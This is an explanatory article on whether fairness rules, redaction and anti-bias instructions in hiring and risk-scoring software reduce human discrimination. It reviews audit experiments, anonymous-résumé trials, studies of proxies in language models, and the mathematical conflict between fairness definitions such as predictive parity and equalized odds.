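# Fairness rules and anti-bias instructions in AI, and whether they reduce human bias

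## The human bias to be reduced and the proposal to filter it out by rule

Fairness rules and anti-bias instructions are restrictions that people write into decision-making software so that a person's race, gender or other group membership does not change how the software treats them. Characteristics like these, on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment, are called protected attributes. A fairness rule might hide the attribute from the software or require the software's outputs to satisfy a formula. An anti-bias instruction is a plain sentence telling a system such as ChatGPT or Claude to ignore the attribute. Both reflect a proposal that several economists, psychologists and philosophers set out in 2019 and 2020. Because people discriminate and are hard to train out of it, they suggested giving part of the decision to a program and writing the remedy into it.

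The decisions are everyday ones: which applicants a recruiter invites to interview, whether a bank lends and at what rate, what mark and comments a pupil's essay gets, and how much help a service desk gives a customer.

A fairness rule can work perfectly in the software without making anyone's treatment fairer, for instance if managers overrule the shortlist the software produces. Whether people are treated more fairly than they were by humans alone is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires a baseline measure of how much people discriminate without software.

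### Measuring discrimination by people

Comparing the hiring rates of Black and white workers does not establish whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. They used the paired-name test, in which, in its simplest form, the researcher submits applications that differ only in the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent each employer several different but comparable résumés and assigned the names at random, so that the other differences between résumés average out over thousands of applications.

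They picked first names that were far more common among Black or among white babies in Massachusetts birth records, and checked in a street survey that people read the names as intended. Then they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one of each. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 27% for white-sounding names but by only 8% for Black-sounding names, and the 8% rise could have been due to chance. Employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" did no better than the rest, which is a reason to doubt that a written statement of good intent is enough to reduce bias.

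Bertrand and Mullainathan list the limits of their design. It measures callbacks rather than jobs or wages, some employers may not notice a name, and many people find work through friends rather than newspapers.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the same kind of test at a much larger scale. They chose 108 very large companies, aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties, and sent up to eight applications per vacancy, in pairs with one Black name and one white name. Across 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. Employers therefore contacted applicants with white names about 9% more often, far below the 50% in the earlier experiment. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and point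 out that a gap of two percentage points is smaller in relative terms when employers contact a quarter of all applicants.

The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no average gender gap, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women by amounts that cancelled out. An audit that measures only a software product's average gap across many employers could miss such differences. Companies that ran their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, so hiring procedure may matter as well as attitude.

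### What the law counts as discrimination

An employer who passes over a résumé because of the applicant's name has committed what US law calls disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The employer need not be hostile. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that a firm may not penalise women as a group even if it has sound statistics showing that women leave the job sooner.

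Disparate impact is the use of a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose a security firm requires every guard to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes. If the test excludes many more women than men, the firm has to show that the test is strongly connected to the work. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers only disparate treatment, while some civil rights statutes cover both. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

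In 1978, US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting possible disparate impact in hiring. The rule compares selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer accepts or recommends. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer takes 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. With ten applicants in each group, the same ratio could easily be due to chance, so auditors usually also check whether the gap is statistically significant. A gap is an adverse impact if it is statistically significant and the ratio is below 0.8.

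It is instructive to put the two experiments through this arithmetic, treating a callback as a selection:

| Experiment | Rate, white names | Rate, Black names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 0.92 |

As a group, the 108 companies comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. But chance can't plausibly explain their racial gap, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 of them as very likely discriminating against Black applicants. Software that passes the rule may therefore still treat people differently by race.

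### Why not train the people?

Many organisations have tried to reduce human bias by running courses on implicit bias, meaning stereotypes and prejudices that act automatically and without intent. The philosophers Lin, Hung and Huang (2020) report in *Engineering Equity* that eight of seventeen exercises tested by psychologists shifted people's implicit associations, but those effects lasted no more than a few hours or days. A better score on a test of implicit associations also does not reliably change what a person does. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (2024), a review of 77 studies, found that about two-thirds of the trainings were not specific about the prejudice or stereotyping they set out to address. However, Walker, Lydston and colleagues (2025), in a brief for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, report positive effects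 for health-care workers.

The most useful review here is *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025). It covers 38 studies in which somebody made a decision about another person, such as a verdict, a grade or a hire, and excludes studies that measured only attitudes. Changes to the procedure (a fixed scoring rubric, a decision protocol, control over what information the decision-maker sees) consistently worked better than attempts to change attitudes or awareness. Most of the tests took place in simulated settings, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts in a real workplace. Still, this finding supports the software proposal more strongly than the weakness of training does, because limiting people's discretion seems to help, and handing a decision to a program limits it about as much as possible.

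### The proposal and its authors

In *Will AI Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring?*, first published by Harvard Business Review in 2019, the psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic imagines a fair-minded recruiter who keeps telling himself not to think about the candidate being a woman. The harder he tries, the more he thinks about it. Chamorro-Premuzic, then chief talent scientist at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, argues that software avoids this problem because its developers can train it to ignore gender and look only for signs of talent. But he says they must train it on real performance data. If they train it to predict which candidates human interviewers will like, it will reproduce the interviewers' bias and make it worse.

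Lin, Hung and Huang take up his suggestion that programmers can specify which information counts and so leave stereotypes out. They concede that actual systems have perpetuated bias, but they consider the resulting pessimism premature. They identify three places where software could intervene: the information a recruiter receives, the recruiter's thinking, and the resulting judgement. They expect a combination of measures to work better than any single one. Their framework is philosophical and includes no experiment, and they say that specific versions need testing. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, examine two claims that recruitment-AI companies already make to customers. The first is that their tools assess candidates objectively by removing race and gender, and the second is that this removal makes recruitment fairer.

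Sendhil Mullainathan, co-author of the 2004 experiment, reached the proposal by a different route. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares that experiment with a later study, in which he and his colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Detecting the employers' bias had taken months of faxing fictitious résumés and waiting for voicemails, while detecting the program's bias took a statistical comparison of its ratings for hundreds of thousands of patients. The program rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally sick white patients because its builders had used past spending to measure sickness, and society spends less on Black patients. Correcting this would more than double the number of Black patients who got extra help. Both the researchers and the manufacturer built prototypes of a correction,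 but nobody has a comparable way to correct a hiring manager's bias.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. When a manager rejects a woman, they point out, nobody can establish why, not even the manager, since people often do not know what influenced them. Statistics can show that employers discriminate on average without proving that any single decision was discriminatory. If a firm has made ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, no court will find two candidates similar enough to compare. With a program, an investigator can make that comparison by changing one detail of an application, running it again, and seeing whether the decision changes. She can also check what outcome the program's builders told it to predict, and from which data. Because the program has no prejudice of its own and no motive to hide anything, any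 bias in it comes from people's choices, which others can inspect.

This works only if the builders choose a sensible outcome and decent data, they store the data and the program, and someone with authority checks both. The people who use the program must also mostly follow it, because each override brings back unexplained human judgement, though it at least leaves a record. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, software could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that everything depended on "proper regulation", and that the United States did not have it.

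The usual objection is that the software will copy the bias it should remove. MIT Sloan, the business school, recently published a piece arguing that the problem in hiring is human, not technological, and that algorithms will reproduce organisations' inequities until organisations define and reward talent more fairly. Mullainathan partly agrees. In a Chicago Booth interview, *Sendhil Mullainathan Says AI Can Counter Human Biases*, he says that algorithms tend to reflect whatever is in the data, whereas people look at the same skewed data and then add a bias of their own. If he is right, software that only copies the bias in its data is still an improvement on human judgement. But Chamorro-Premuzic, who is on the same side of the debate, warns that a badly trained program exaggerates that bias. Only comparisons of people and programs on real cases can show which is less biased.

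### How the software reaches a decision

Two kinds of program are in use. One is the scoring model, a statistical model trained on past cases that gives each person a number. A police department might use one to rank applicants. The developers assemble a table with a row for each officer hired in the past, with some columns for what the application said and one for how the officer turned out. They must decide what "turned out well" means, because a model trained to predict arrests will favour different applicants from one trained to predict rapport with the community. A training procedure then finds which columns predicted the outcome and how much weight each should carry. If left-handed officers did as well as right-handed ones, handedness gets no weight. The developers test the model on past cases they had set aside. The model then scores each new application, and the department interviews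 everyone above a cut-off.

Kleinberg and colleagues note two weaknesses in this recipe. The table has outcomes only for people the department hired, so it has little or no data on groups the department used to turn away. And a model with no column for race can still use a proxy, a permitted piece of information from which a protected attribute can be guessed. In a segregated country, a postcode or high school name is often a proxy for race.

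A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, reads and writes text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. A recruiter gives it a job description and a résumé and asks whether to interview the person, yes or no. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the software either takes the likelier word or draws one at random in those proportions, in which case the same résumé can get different answers on different runs. Many models first write out some reasoning, produced in the same way, and the answer then depends on that text too. Nobody can remove gender by deleting a column, because the first name, the pronouns and the captaincy of a women's football team are all words in the résumé that enter the calculation.

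Kleinberg and colleagues confined the argument about inspection to systems whose training procedure, training data and finished model are fixed and stored. A recruiter who rents a language model usually cannot see the training data, and nobody trained the model to predict success in that job. She can still change the name on a résumé and run it again, but she cannot trace a gap in the results back to the choice that caused it.

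### Where a rule can act

There are four places to put a rule.

- The input. Someone removes names, photographs or other details before the model, or the human, sees the file.
- The training objective. Developers of a scoring model normally tell the training procedure to make its predictions as accurate as possible. They can add a condition, for example that the selection rates of men and women stay close together, and accept some loss of accuracy in return. There are several such conditions, and in general they cannot all hold at once.
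- The output. The model stays as it is, and someone adjusts the cut-offs or reorders the shortlist until the results meet a target. In the United States, a cut-off that depends on an applicant's race can itself be disparate treatment.
- The written instruction. The user of a language model adds a sentence telling it not to let race or gender affect its answer.

A developer who deletes a column knows the model will never read it, but a model told to ignore the name on a résumé still processes the name along with the instruction.

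## Hiding names, race and gender from the decision-maker

The simplest fairness rule is to delete the protected attribute before a person or program makes the decision. For a scoring model, the developers remove the field for gender or race from the table of past cases, train the model on the remaining fields, and leave the same field out of every new application.

A résumé has no separate column for name, race or gender, so somebody has to redact it by replacing the identifying text with neutral wording. "Maria Lopez led her team" becomes "The applicant led their team". This takes more work in languages that mark gender in more words, such as German. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) redacted German résumés by deleting the block of personal data, searching the other sections for the name, and then neutralising the grammar. *Beraterin*, a female consultant,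 became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*.

The method matters when people do the redacting. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in several countries, reports that a German pilot compared several methods. A standard application form that never asks for identifying details worked well. Blacking out those details on finished applications was slow, expensive and prone to error.

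Removing only an explicit label, such as a gender field, may do very little to reduce bias. Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between a man and a woman for promotions, loans, university places and similar opportunities in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. Each model judged every pair of files twice, with the genders swapped, so an impartial model would pick women half the time. The models picked women 56.4% of the time. When Rozado removed the gender field but left the names, the figure fell only to 54.1%.

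### How a proxy rebuilds the gap

Removing the names as well still leaves proxies. Suppose an employer has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, all equally qualified. Its biased managers accepted 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and paid no attention to where anyone lived. But most of group A lives in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. The developers delete the group column and train a scoring model on the only information left, the part of town where each applicant lives.

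| Part of town | Group A | Group B | Accepted in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 0.54 |
| South | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 0.36 |

The model has correctly learned that northerners did better. If the employer now accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it takes all the northerners and none of the southerners, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio falls from 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 under the managers to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 under the model, so the gap grows even though the model has no information about group membership.

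The cut-off widens the gap because it turns a modest difference in scores into acceptance for applicants from one side of town and rejection for those from the other. If the employer instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score, it would accept 50.4% of group A and 39.6% of group B, shrinking the gap from 30 points to about 11. How much of the old bias remains therefore depends on how closely the proxy correlates with group membership and how the employer uses the scores.

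In this example, the developers could also delete the part of town. Every applicant would then score 0.45, closing the gap. But a real application contains hundreds of details, many of them weak proxies that together form a strong one.

Amazon ran into this problem with a recruiting tool it began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) described the tool in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, and on some 50,000 terms that appeared in them. The models gave little weight to common programming skills, but they marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess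 club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but nobody could be sure they wouldn't learn to use others. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report therefore doesn't establish that any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

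### Telling a proxy from a qualification

Many proxies are also qualifications, so deleting every proxy would also remove relevant information about candidates. Men may mention a robotics club more often than women do, but membership is also some evidence that a person can build things. Years of experience can differ by gender and still matter for the job. Disparate-impact law excuses a gap that comes from real job requirements, so someone has to work out how much of the gap comes from them.

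Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to do this with a causal method. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that gender, race, age, education, experience, names and home states go together roughly as they do among real workers. Language models, and related models that read images, then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues split the effect of gender on the score into three parts:

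total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The direct effect is how much the average score would change if the women became men but kept the education, experience, names and home states they have as women. In symbols, this is E[Y(man, W(woman))] − E[Y(woman)], where E is the average, Y is the score, and W(woman) is everything on the list above that gender could have influenced, held at its values for women. For the effect through qualifications, only education and experience change to what they would have been for men. For the effect through proxies, only names and home states change. The sizes of these last two effects can depend on which set of variables changes first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders.

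Suppose men score 3 points higher than women on average, of which 1 point is direct, 1.5 come through qualifications and 0.5 through proxies. An employer could try to defend the 1.5 points by showing that the job needs those qualifications, but would have no such defence for the rest. The split can also reveal effects that a comparison of averages misses. If the direct effect is +2 and the other two add up to −2, men and women get the same average score even though gender affects the result.

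Yu and colleagues ran 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race). In 53 of them, the attribute affected scores through both qualifications and proxies. In six, opposing effects cancelled out. In 80, the résumé neither stated the attribute nor carried a photograph, yet the attribute still had a direct effect in 49 of those. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred it from details such as names. The method sorts some details into coarse categories, so part of what it labels direct is probably proxy information that the categories missed. Because the names stayed on these résumés, the result doesn't show whether removing them would help.

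The method also requires someone to decide which features count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues count education as a legitimate one, but say that other classifications are possible. If schools treated the groups unequally, a model that rewards education passes that inequality on, and so does a recruiter who reads anonymous applications.

### Trials with human decision-makers

Trials of hiding identity from human decision-makers have had mixed results, and the best-known one went badly. One might have expected this to work better with people than with AI, because a human recruiter doesn't search ten years of records for words that predict success.

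France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous job applications but never enforced it. In 2009 the government set up a voluntary programme instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated that programme. When a firm with more than fifty employees asked the public employment service to pre-screen applicants, the service invited it to take part, and 62% of invited firms agreed. For each vacancy, the firm was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary résumés or anonymous ones, from which the service had removed the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

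*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that firms receiving ordinary résumés had an interview rate 2.4 percentage points lower for minority candidates than for others. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring also grew, by 3.7 points. According to early figures in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, candidates of foreign origin or from poor neighbourhoods had a one in ten chance of an interview with their names on the résumé and a one in 22 chance without. For everyone else, the chance rose from one in eight with names to one in six without.

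Behaghel and colleagues explain this by noting that the firms that volunteered were unusual. With ordinary résumés, these firms had been more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. They had also given less weight to a gap in someone's work history if the candidate belonged to a minority, presumably because recruiters knew that such candidates have a harder time finding work. When the résumés were anonymous, recruiters could still see the gap but couldn't tell whether the candidate belonged to a minority, so they could no longer make this allowance.

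The government abandoned the policy in 2015. But the trial couldn't measure the effect of anonymity at the firms that declined to take part, where one would expect it to help most.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the problem of volunteers by assigning reviewers at random at an international computational neuroscience conference, which had 657 submitted papers and 245 reviewers. Each paper received scores from two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Hiding the names all but eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. It also narrowed the difference in scores between applicants from top-20 universities and the rest. Uchida's column for the economics network CEPR, *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), reports that five years later, the blind scores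 had been as good as the other scores at predicting citations and publications. One reason is that reviewers who saw the names had been too pessimistic about students' papers, so the blind reviewers lost little by not knowing who was a student.

This is strong evidence that blinding can work without lowering quality. It is weaker evidence about protected attributes, because being a student isn't one and Uchida found no significant change by gender. There is better evidence on gender from Gothenburg, Sweden, where some districts of the local administration used anonymous applications between 2004 and 2006. IZA World of Labor reports that women got more interviews and job offers as a result, although migrants did not get more offers. But at a European economics research institute that had been trying to recruit more women, anonymity reduced the number of women invited.

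The review concludes that the effect depends on how recruiters treated applicants before. Hiding identity helps a group they had been discriminating against, hurts a group they had been favouring, and changes nothing if they had been treating everyone alike. Most experiments with fictitious applicants find discrimination, so according to the review, anonymity should help more often than not, at least until the interview, when the employer meets the candidate.

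### What language models infer from a redacted résumé

A language model's training text contains many associations between groups of people and their hobbies, clubs and turns of phrase. Several studies from 2026 test whether models can use these associations after names are removed.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a plain résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 variants of each résumé. The variants had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The researchers chose these details to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, for example by listing Tamil as a language or baking as a hobby. The models tested predicted both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The languages alone were enough to predict ethnicity, while the gender predictions relied mostly on activities and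 hobbies.

The clues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, variants suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. When each variant competed against the plain résumé, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical clues, so they treat this as a measure of how vulnerable the models are rather than an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

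An employer could also delete the language line. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language, and only the sentences about community work, activities and interests varied. Nine publicly downloadable models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

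Yet Chen and Xiao detected no effect on decisions. When the models scored the résumés out of 100, any general difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points. When the researchers forced the models to choose between two résumés, a large gap appeared, with an impact ratio of 0.39, but it disappeared once the models could declare a tie. The forced choices depended mostly on which résumé came first.

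These two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so those models could not show a gap in shortlisting between groups. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses, and in one test they counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. A difference of one point can decide whether a candidate reaches it. So a model may treat groups almost identically on average and still favour one when an employer takes only the highest scorers.

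Writing style is harder to redact than a list of hobbies. Leininger and colleagues gave language models anonymous profiles of job seekers, added a man's or a woman's name, and asked for a German résumé. They then redacted the résumés as described above and trained a simple word-counting program to guess whether the name had been a man's or a woman's. It was right for 83% of résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 88% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, when the name was a woman's. When it was a man's, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, and the redaction turned this into *Fach-mann/-frau*, which still revealed the gender. The program could hardly tell German from Turkish names. Applicants who use AI to write a résumé can avoid the problem by leaving their name out of the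 request.

Text written by people reveals less, at least in one case. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) tested models on letters for applicants to a medical residency programme. After the researchers changed all names and pronouns to female ones, models still guessed the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. Removing the adjectives, verbs and nouns that most strongly indicated gender lowered this to 60%. That is above chance, but a recruiter who relied on such guesses would be wrong about 40% of the time.

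### When deletion is enough

Defenders of redaction can reply that a name is the most direct clue to identity, so removing it helps even if other clues remain. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much it helps. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini (both now old), to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%.

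The versions differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top and in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied these separately. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only about half of the cases, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The wording had an effect in every case. Redacting the top of the résumé would therefore have removed a useful part of the gap, but not all of it. However, the researchers inserted the stereotyped wording themselves, and real résumés may contain less of it. In Rozado's experiments with ethnicity, deleting the ethnicity field eliminated a gap that was already tiny.

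Deleting identity details is most likely to be enough when the decision-maker has been using identity against people, the rest of the file holds only faint clues to it, and using those clues brings no advantage. A scoring model trained on biased past decisions fails the last condition, because the clues help it predict those decisions and it will therefore learn to use them. A language model not trained on an employer's past decisions may recognise that an applicant is Vietnamese without scoring her differently, as in Chen and Xiao's experiment. An employer can check this by changing the hobbies or wording on redacted résumés and seeing whether the scores change.

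### Checking and correcting a blind system

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing who belongs to which group. If the employer in the worked example had erased group membership from all its records, it would know that it had accepted everyone from the north and nobody from the south, but it could not find out that this meant accepting 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Yu and colleagues had to invent their résumés partly for this reason, since collections of real ones usually leave out race and gender to protect privacy.

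The usual remedy is to collect the information but store it separately, so the decision-maker never sees it and an auditor can add it back afterwards. Rozado recommends this combination of masking identity and monitoring results by group.

Correcting a gap is harder than finding it. Suppose a two-year break in employment predicts poor performance among majority applicants, but among minority applicants it mostly means that other employers turned them away. A scoring model with a column for group membership can learn to give the break less weight for minority applicants, much as the French recruiters did when they could see the names. Without that column, the model has to use one weight for everybody, which will be too harsh on minority applicants. But in the United States, using race to set the weight risks a claim of disparate treatment.

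## Turning fairness into a formula, and why the formulas conflict

An auditor who adds group membership back to an employer's records can compare the groups in many ways, and somebody has to decide which measure should be equal across them. A fairness constraint is that choice written as a formula that the software's decisions must satisfy.

Before a programmer can write a fairness formula, the builders of the scoring model must decide what counts as doing well. Most of the formulas also require a yes or no on whether each applicant meets that standard, even applicants the employer turned away. The selection decision can also change the outcome, because a student's chance of graduating depends partly on which college admits her. So "qualified" has to mean that a person would do well if selected.

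The programmer must also choose which groups to compare, decide how close counts as equal, and check whether selection is good or bad for the person. For example, a person wrongly selected by a hiring program gets a job, while one wrongly marked as dangerous by a court's program may go to jail.

### Five definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, Y is 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not. D is 1 if the software selects the applicant and 0 if not, S is their score, and G is the applicant's group. P(D=1 | G=A) is the share of group A that the software selects.

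Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D=1 | G=A) = P(D=1 | G=B)

The idea behind demographic parity is that jobs, loans and university places should go to each group in proportion to the number who apply. Y doesn't appear in the formula, so the formula doesn't account for who is qualified. A program that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would break demographic parity if a larger share of one group's applicants were qualified. Many writers reject demographic parity for this reason, according to Hedden (2021) in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The formula also doesn't restrict which members of a group are selected. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mention a firm that picks the "wrong" members of a minority, possibly to prove a point about them.

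Equalized odds requires equal chances for people who would do equally well:

P(D=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=1, G=B)

P(D=1 | Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=0, G=B)

Equalized odds requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds for unqualified applicants. This means the software's false negative rate (the share of qualified applicants it rejects) and false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants it selects) must each be equal across the two groups. The moral idea is that group membership shouldn't affect how likely a person is to be harmed by a mistake or benefit from one.

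Predictive parity concerns only the people the software selects:

P(Y=1 | D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=B)

Among the people hired, the same share must turn out to be qualified in every group. A manager then has no statistical reason to doubt the ability of new hires from one group more than those from another.

Calibration makes a similar demand of each score:

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=B), for every score s

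A stricter version also requires both sides to equal s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the true figure were 80% in one group and 60% in the other, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to treat the groups differently. Predictive parity counts everyone above the cut-off together, so a calibrated program can still fail it if one group has more people far above the cut-off.

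Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, compares people rather than groups:

distance(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and M(x) lists the chances the program gives x of each possible outcome. The number d(x, y), from 0 to 1, measures how different the two are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most 10 percentage points. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this rule to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

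The difficulty is choosing the measure d. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) suggests that students with similar academic preparation should get similar decisions, but somebody has to decide whether a good grade from a weak school shows the same preparation as a slightly worse one from a strong school. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups, taken as a whole, are close together on that measure.

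### Deriving the conflict

The conflict between these formulas became a public dispute in 2016, over COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates were unequal, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program met the standard of predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

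Both had their facts right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates followed from predictive parity, using this identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate p is the share of a group that is qualified (in the COMPAS case, the share that reoffends). PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups.

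The identity follows from counting. The software correctly selects a fraction p × (1−FNR) of all applicants. For each correct selection, it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 75% means one wrong selection for every three correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong selections as a fraction of all applicants. Dividing that by 1−p, the fraction of applicants who are unqualified, gives the false positive rate.

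Suppose two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates. Every term on the right side of the equation is then equal except p/(1−p), so the false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a program that never selects an unqualified person and one that never selects a qualified person.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the software selects 75% of the qualified applicants, and 75% of the applicants it selects are qualified.

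| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 375 | 150 |
| Unqualified and selected | 125 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 125 / 500 = 25% | 50 / 800 = 6.25% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The software satisfies predictive parity and gives qualified people the same chance of passing in both groups. But an unqualified member of A is four times as likely to pass as an unqualified member of B, and the impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

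The employer could enforce demographic parity by selecting 300 more people from B. Only 50 qualified members of B remain, so even if the software found all of them, 200 of the 500 people selected from B would be qualified, or 40%, compared with 75% in A. To meet only the four-fifths rule, the employer would have to select 400 people from B in total, of whom at most half could be qualified. The employer could instead reach parity by cutting A's selections to 200, but it would then reject at least 300 of A's 500 qualified applicants.

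The employer could enforce equalized odds while still selecting 75% of qualified applicants by selecting another 150 unqualified people from B, which would raise B's false positive rate to 25%. The impact ratio would rise to 0.7, but only 43% of the people selected from B would be qualified. The 50 qualified members of B whom the software had wrongly rejected would still be rejected. Lowering A's false positive rate instead would require better information about A's applicants, or a stricter cut-off that would also reject more of A's qualified applicants.

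Demographic parity also conflicts with both other formulas. If the groups have equal error rates, the difference between their selection rates is (0.5 − 0.2) × (1 − FNR − FPR). This is zero only if qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of selection, which makes the software no better than choosing at random. If selection rates and PPV are both equal, the software selects the same number of qualified people from each group, so a qualified member of A is only 40% as likely to be selected as a qualified member of B.

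In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, then by the identity, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

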